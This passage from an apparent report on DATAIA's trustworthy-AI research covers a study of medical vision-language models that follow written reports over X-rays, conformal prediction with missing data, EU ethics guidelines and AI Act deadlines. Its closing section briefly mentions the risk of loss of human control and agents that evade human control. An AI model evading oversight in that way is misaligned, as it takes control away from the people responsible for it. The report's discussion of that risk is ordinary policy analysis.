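| 40 | 60% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14, so confidence and accuracy are 14 percentage points apart on average. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The measure does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it would still be 0.14 if 65% of the second set of answers had been correct instead of 55%.

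Calibration worsened when the researchers swapped the reports. LLaVA-Med and Llama 3.2 were even right less often when they were more confident. Much of this overconfidence follows directly from the models' reliance on text, though Restrepo and colleagues describe it as a secondary failure. If a model uses only the report and is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, it will be just as confident when given a report with the opposite diagnosis, but right only about 10% of the time.

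### Is it wrong to follow the report?

The swap test gives good evidence about which input determines a model's answer, but it is harder to tell whether relying on that input is a mistake. A radiology report normally records what a specialist saw in the image. If a model is bad at interpreting X-rays, as the image-only results suggest, it makes sense for it to rely on the report. The remedy would then be to improve the model's vision, since making it rely less on reports would lead to more errors.

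The chest X-ray labels are also a problem because they probably come from the reports themselves. If so, the original reports will nearly always agree with the "correct" diagnosis, and a swapped report will more or less state the opposite one. A model that correctly extracts the diagnosis from the swapped report will then be marked wrong. Restrepo and colleagues note that some reports and notes are inconclusive, so only the image can settle the diagnosis. Separate results for those patients would be much more informative.

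Even so, a hospital has good reason to worry about a model that ignores the scan. The hospital may want the model to catch what the first reader missed, and reports sometimes end up in the wrong patient's file. A careful doctor who saw a scan of a healthy lung with a report of pneumonia would point out the mismatch. The study does not show whether the models could have done the same, because the prompts asked only for a diagnosis.

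The researchers also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. In the single X-ray case they use as an illustration, the weights on the image stayed fairly steady from word to word as the model wrote its answer, while those on the text shifted. Restrepo and colleagues take this as a sign that the image had little influence. But steady weights could also mean that the model kept using the same features of the image, so the swaps are much better evidence.

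The results come from fairly small open models, two of them with 7 billion parameters, and a different prompt might have produced different answers. Restrepo and colleagues left larger closed models, such as GPT and Gemini, to future work. Those models have improved a great deal since the study, so its flip rates are not reliable estimates for the medical AI of late 2026. The test would be easy to repeat, though, because calculating the flip rate requires only a model's answers. A hospital could run it on a commercial system without access to the system's inner workings.

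### Prediction intervals when data are missing

The CORDIS list of DeMythif.AI publications contains only the Restrepo study, but at least two papers by Jiarong Fan and colleagues also acknowledge funding from the programme and from DATAIA's own grants. Fan presented the first at the fellows' *DeMythif.AI Breakfast* in February 2026. Both papers deal with models that may have to make predictions for patients with incomplete records, a common problem in medical data.

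Their starting point is conformal prediction, a method for putting a reliable margin of error around any model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care. Researchers test it on 99 past patients who were not in its training data and sort its errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is three days, they extend each new prediction by three days in both directions, so a predicted stay of five days becomes an interval of two to eight days. As long as new patients resemble the past ones, at least 90% of these intervals will contain the true length of stay.

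That 90% is an average over all patients. If nine patients in ten have complete records, the intervals could be right for 93% of them and only 63% of the others, and still average 90%. Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, found a gap of this kind in synthetic data with ten variables, any of which could be missing. They filled in the missing values with estimates, as analysts usually do, and then applied conformal prediction. The intervals contained the true value 90.6% of the time overall, but only 61.8% of the time for the worst combination of missing variables.

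Fan and colleagues wanted 90% coverage for every combination of missing values. Their method fills in all the gaps in past patients' records. For each new patient, it then hides the values in those records that are missing from the new patient's record, and calculates the margin of error from these cases with the same information. Filled-in values are never quite like real ones, so a second model learns to tell them apart, and the method gives more weight to the most realistic records. This weighting seems to matter less than the hiding, since the worst coverage on the synthetic data was already about 89% without the weighting.

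An earlier method by other researchers also reaches the target, but often with very wide intervals. Fan and colleagues' intervals were about 30% narrower on the synthetic data and 10% to 12% narrower on a real dataset on concrete strength. The advantage shrinks as the number of variables grows. With 100 variables, one version of the new method had intervals only about 7% narrower, and the other had coverage of about 88%, slightly below the target. The proof of 90% coverage assumes that the weights are exactly right, but in practice the second model estimates them.

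*Beyond Imputation*, a follow-up by Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), no longer fills in missing values. It uses decision trees, which can handle a missing value directly by sending the case down one of the branches. The method learns how wide each interval should be from the trees' outputs and a list of which values are missing. For each measurement, it guarantees 90% coverage among the patients who lack it. It gives the same guarantee for every combination of missing measurements that occurs in the calibration data, but only an approximate one for other combinations. The paper's hospital data has 300 variables, so most possible combinations never occur.

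These data came from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and the task was to predict the length of stay in intensive care. The test set contained 2,331 cases with 50 different combinations of missing values. For each combination, Fan and colleagues measured how far coverage fell below the 90% target, counting zero where it met the target, and then averaged these shortfalls. The average was under half a percentage point for their method and 4.9 points for a version that filled in the missing values, with intervals of about the same width. That version's overall coverage was 89%, close to the 90% target, but it missed the target for 27 of the 50 combinations.

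Two other methods had slightly smaller shortfalls than the new one, but wider intervals. The new method was least reliable for patients whose records had combinations of gaps that were rare in the calibration data. The intervals are also wide in absolute terms, at roughly 115 units. If the unit is hours, as seems likely, that is almost five days, which would limit how much they could help a ward plan its beds.

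Results from other DeMythif.AI theses may take longer. ABG's *Apprentissage profond pour une reconstruction explicable et efficiente d'IRM dynamiques* advertised a thesis on explainable methods for reconstructing moving MRI images, to start in October 2025.

### Attention and blood cells

Two of the modular chairs that DATAIA awarded in 2025 and 2026 approach explanation differently. Pablo Piantanida of CentraleSupélec, Claire Boyer of the Orsay mathematics laboratory and Etienne Boursier of Inria lead one of these, CentOrIA, which studies attention-based models. According to CentraleSupélec, they will use probability, optimisation and information theory to study how attention organises information. They also want to understand how models learn the structure of a sequence by predicting what comes next, and how they pick up a new task from examples in a prompt, without further training. They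 will also study how several AI agents can communicate efficiently and cooperate.

This is basic theory and will not produce explanations for patients or job applicants any time soon, but it could help with problems like the one in the Restrepo study, where the researchers had to guess what steady attention to an image meant. A good theory might establish when attention weights show what influenced an answer and when they are misleading.

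The other chair concerns clonal haematopoiesis, a condition in which a mutated blood stem cell multiplies until its descendants make up a noticeable share of a person's blood cells. Its leaders are Elsa Bernard of the Gustave Roussy cancer centre and Stergios Christodoulidis of CentraleSupélec, who co-wrote the Restrepo study. They plan to develop deep learning tools that detect the condition from blood smears and from fragments of DNA circulating in the blood. The tools should also predict where a mutation came from, because these fragments can come from a tumour or from blood cells, and a doctor could mistake one for the other.

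Bernard and Christodoulidis will also apply explainable AI to images of tumour tissue and to maps of gene activity within it. They hope to learn how mutated immune cells change a tumour's surroundings and affect its growth. Here they will use explanations to generate biological hypotheses rather than to justify a decision to a patient. If a model predicts faster growth from a certain pattern of cells, the pattern may cause the growth, result from it, or merely accompany it. Biologists would need laboratory experiments to find out which.

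## How the programme compares with European work on trustworthy AI

DATAIA set its agenda about a year before the European Union had its own description of trustworthy AI. In June 2018 the European Commission set up a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines were voluntary, but the Commission says they guided its later legislation, including the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

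### Seven requirements and the 2018 agenda

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, described the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members began with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They derived seven requirements from these and wrote a list of questions to help developers apply them. The first draft drew more than 500 comments, many of them contradictory. In July 2020 the group issued a final checklist, ALTAI, which developers fill in themselves.

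Nozha Boujemaa joined the group while she was director of DATAIA, according to Bdaily's *Université Paris-Saclay to advise EU on AI strategy* (2018). Her OECD profile, *Nozha Boujemaa*, describes her as the group's vice-chair and credits her with leading the development of the guidelines. Her own contribution to the content is hard to judge, since people often supply such profiles themselves and the text was a compromise among 52 members. Her DATAIA slides from July 2018 already contain many of the same terms, such as traceability, auditability and accountability, but other organisations were using them too, so the overlap is weak evidence that DATAIA influenced the guidelines.

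The table compares the seven requirements with the agenda in the slides *Human Values-Centric AI, Technological Challenges* (Boujemaa, 2018). The last column covers work that DATAIA or its doctoral programmes helped to fund.

| Requirement (2019) | Closest items in DATAIA's 2018 agenda | Funded work |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Interactive monitoring of decision systems | Partly: HistorIA, Bad Nudge – Bad Robot |
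| Technical robustness and safety | Robust, reproducible learning; secure data processing | Partly: calibration and prediction intervals, little on attacks |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy by design; learning methods that protect privacy | Yes: GDP-ERE |
| Transparency | Explainability by design; traceability | Yes: HistorIA, the study of medical vision-language models |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Equity by design; audits for discrimination | Yes: VADORE, the chair on competing objectives |
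| Societal and environmental well-being | Low-energy computing | Very little: energy saving is a DeMythif.AI theme; no project on effects on society or democracy |
| Accountability | Audits; responsibility by design | Partly: GDP-ERE on legal liability, no project devoted to audits |

Boujemaa's slides list eight projects about to start, while Laboratoire DANTE reported five. One of the eight, Bad Nudge – Bad Robot, concerned the ethics of machines that "nudge" people in conversation, steering their choices without forcing them. Another, PEPER, used machine learning to predict how much renewable energy people produce and consume. That may help the environment, but under the guidelines, developers should also limit the damage that AI systems themselves cause.

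The gap on audits is surprising because they were so prominent in the agenda. TransAlgo, Inria's transparency platform, had a working group on auditing rankings and recommendations, and four French regulators contributed to the platform. The closest thing to an audit among DATAIA's own results is VADORE's study of gender gaps. The researchers were examining their own software and had full access to it, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

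Resistance to attack also received little attention. Boujemaa's slides mention adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. None of the eight projects was about them, although Wassermann reports that a visiting professor's collaboration later extended to attacks on image-analysis networks.

### Can software be trustworthy?

One member of the expert group, the Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the guidelines as soon as they appeared. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called them a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best text in the world on the subject. His main objection, in the extract in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, was that trustworthy AI is "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also thought that good, robust AI would help an untrustworthy company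 or government behave unethically more effectively, and that talk of trustworthy AI mainly served to make an investment strategy look good.

*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reasoning behind the first objection. On one common view, trusting a person means relying on their goodwill or sense of duty as well as their ability. Software has no goodwill or duties, so on this view it can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Some philosophers avoid this problem by defining trust as well-founded reliance, but then "trustworthy" means little more than "reliable" and leaves out fairness.

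Zanotti and colleagues therefore propose a separate meaning of "trustworthy" for AI, which combines reliability with properties such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. It may do very well in tests and still perform much worse on patients with dark skin if the training and test data included few of them. It may also be impossible to reconstruct how the software reached a diagnosis, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a mistake.

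This answers the conceptual objection well. "Trustworthy" becomes a label for a set of requirements, and researchers can test some of them directly, as VADORE did when it compared recommendations for women and men. Others, such as societal well-being, have no agreed test. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) also warns that the label can mislead people, who may start to assign responsibility to the software.

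Metzinger's political objection is harder to answer, because a secret police force could use a face recognition system that is accurate, unbiased and well documented. But he did not object to testing itself. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and his fellow group member Mark Coeckelbergh picked out compulsory assessments before sale as the strongest proposal in the Commission's 2020 plans for AI.

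### The AI Act's duties and dates

The AI Act requires such assessments for "high-risk" systems, which could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software for sorting CVs, scoring credit and marking exams.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records as signed on 8 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the delay is 16 months for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

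| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment delayed the rules and otherwise made mostly cosmetic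 changes.

DATAIA's research could help with four of the high-risk duties. The first concerns data quality. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and developers must check them for bias. VADORE showed that removing gender from the data is not enough, since a model could infer it from other details.

Developers must also tell the organisations that use a system how to interpret its results and where it is likely to fail. A hospital would want to know, for example, that a diagnostic model tends to follow the written report and ignore the scan, which the swap test measures.

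Human oversight requires that people can understand a system's limits and override it. HistorIA's clustering tool is not high-risk, but its record of which suggestions the user accepted or rejected would be useful in a high-risk tool. The duty of accuracy and robustness requires developers to state how accurate a system is and make it resistant to errors. The DeMythif.AI work on prediction intervals would help developers find patients for whom the average accuracy is misleading.

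### From a research result to a compliant job-matching tool

If France Travail used VADORE's software throughout France, the software would probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that target job advertisements. The classification is less obvious than it is for software that sorts CVs for employers, since VADORE's software recommends vacancies to job seekers.

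The legal duties would fall mainly on the "provider". The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The provider here would probably be France Travail. The Act exempts research before a system reaches the market, but this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. It might therefore not cover VADORE's randomised trial with real job seekers, although another exemption covers systems that exist solely for scientific research.

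France Travail would first have to define the tool's intended purpose, including who would use it and under what conditions, and then show that it works for that purpose. The published results come from one region and end in mid-2022, so the agency would need recent data from the rest of the country. The results also cover only gender, and a tool that treats women and men alike could still disadvantage older or disabled people.

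The Act sets no maximum for the small wage gap VADORE found between the jobs recommended to comparable women and men. France Travail would then have to either justify that gap or reduce it and accept somewhat less accurate recommendations. It would have to do the same for the difference in how far the jobs are from home.

Much of the remaining work is organisational. France Travail would need a process for managing risks, a technical file, automatic logs and instructions for its advisers. It would also have to show that advisers can recognise and override bad recommendations, which accuracy scores don't measure. For hiring tools, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside inspector, then signs a declaration, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

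After the launch, France Travail would have to monitor the tool and correct any problems. An unplanned change that affected compliance would require a new assessment. For example, France Travail might need one if it increased the fairness penalty λ and the recommendations became noticeably less accurate.

### TRUST-AI, Confiance.ai and ANITI

Other programmes in France and Europe work on the same requirements, and some involve people or institutions from Paris-Saclay. DATAIA provided none of the funding described here.

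| Programme | Aim | Partners | Output | Connection with DATAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST-AI | Models that people can read as formulas | Seven organisations, including Inria | A shared software platform, tested on three problems (planned) | Shared researchers and laboratory |
| Confiance.ai and its successor association | Engineering methods for AI in critical products | About 50 companies and research bodies | A methodology and open-source tools | Inria belongs to both; one event on campus |
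| CSIA | The same for generative and hybrid AI | Six companies and three research bodies | About ten industrial test cases (planned) | Université Paris-Saclay is a partner |
| ANITI | Trustworthy and certifiable AI | Toulouse researchers and industry | 18 chairs announced | Separate grant from the same national programme |

TRUST-AI was a four-year European project with about €4 million in funding, coordinated from Portugal. Its French researchers came from TAU, a joint Inria team at Paris-Saclay. DATAIA (2018) lists the team's leader, Marc Schoenauer, among its experts, and he works in the same laboratory as VADORE's computer scientists. According to CORDIS's *Mettre au point des solutions grâce à l’intelligence artificielle*, the partners wanted models that are understandable from the start, and objected to the usual practice of adding an explanation to a model that nobody can follow.

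Their main method was genetic programming. A computer generates many random formulas and measures how well each one fits the data. It keeps the best, combines parts of them, makes small random changes and repeats. A formula for restocking a shop might be "order = 1.2 × average sales − current stock". A manager can read this and object if, for example, the formula favours one customer over another. CNRS's *TRUST-AI, a project working on reliable artificial intelligence* notes that the method works poorly on the large datasets used in deep learning, so the team planned to combine it with neural networks. The test problems were when to operate on rare tumours, how to manage stocks of goods such as fresh food, and how to predict energy demand.

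Confiance.ai was much larger than DATAIA and closer to industry. It had €45 million for 2021 to 2024, more than twice DATAIA's cluster grant, and 13 founders, including Airbus, Renault, Thales and Inria. ActuIA reported in 2022 that more than 100 software components were in development and that the defence and aerospace company Safran had installed a first version of the tools on its own servers. Confiance.ai held its 2022 conference at CentraleSupélec, but the venue is not evidence of who paid for the research.

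After leading Confiance.ai, the research institute IRT SystemX co-founded the European Trustworthy AI Association to maintain and spread the results, as IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* explains. In June 2026 it launched CSIA, a four-year project on generative AI and on hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with physical models or logical rules. Test cases include a chatbot for searching flight records and software that plans ships' routes. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) names Université Paris-Saclay as a partner but does not mention DATAIA. The announcement gives an August 2027 deadline for high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed it. The partners therefore have more time, though the project will still be running when the last of the duties for these systems takes effect in August 2028.

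ANITI, the AI institute in Toulouse, is the closest equivalent to DATAIA, since both won France 2030 cluster grants in 2024. ANITI puts trustworthy AI at the centre of its programme, with an emphasis on systems that can be certified for uses such as transport, whereas trust is only an optional topic in DATAIA's cluster. ANITI received 51 proposals for chairs and reports 18 awards, though its breakdown by type adds up to 19. Six are industrial chairs, for which companies are expected to provide substantial funding. ANITI also formed a partnership with Confiance.ai in 2022 to try out its research on industrial problems.

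DATAIA has no comparable route from research to certified products, but its early projects, such as GDP-ERE and VADORE, were stronger on law and social science. Some newer EU projects cover areas where DATAIA has done little. For example, HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) describes TRUMAN, which works on protecting AI systems against attacks on their security, privacy and fairness.

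### General-purpose models

The AI Act also covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice lists four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. According to the European Parliament's October update, the Commission has not yet requested any harmonised standards for these models. Companies can use the Code to help them comply, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

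DATAIA funds research on this kind of model but has done very little on these risks. Better theory from its chairs on foundation models and on attention might eventually help evaluators understand what a model is doing, but neither chair has announced work on dangerous capabilities or on agents that evade human control. The study of medical vision-language models tested whether they were reliable in one use. Bad Nudge – Bad Robot came closest to addressing one of the four risks, manipulation, but it dates from 2018, before companies released today's chatbots.
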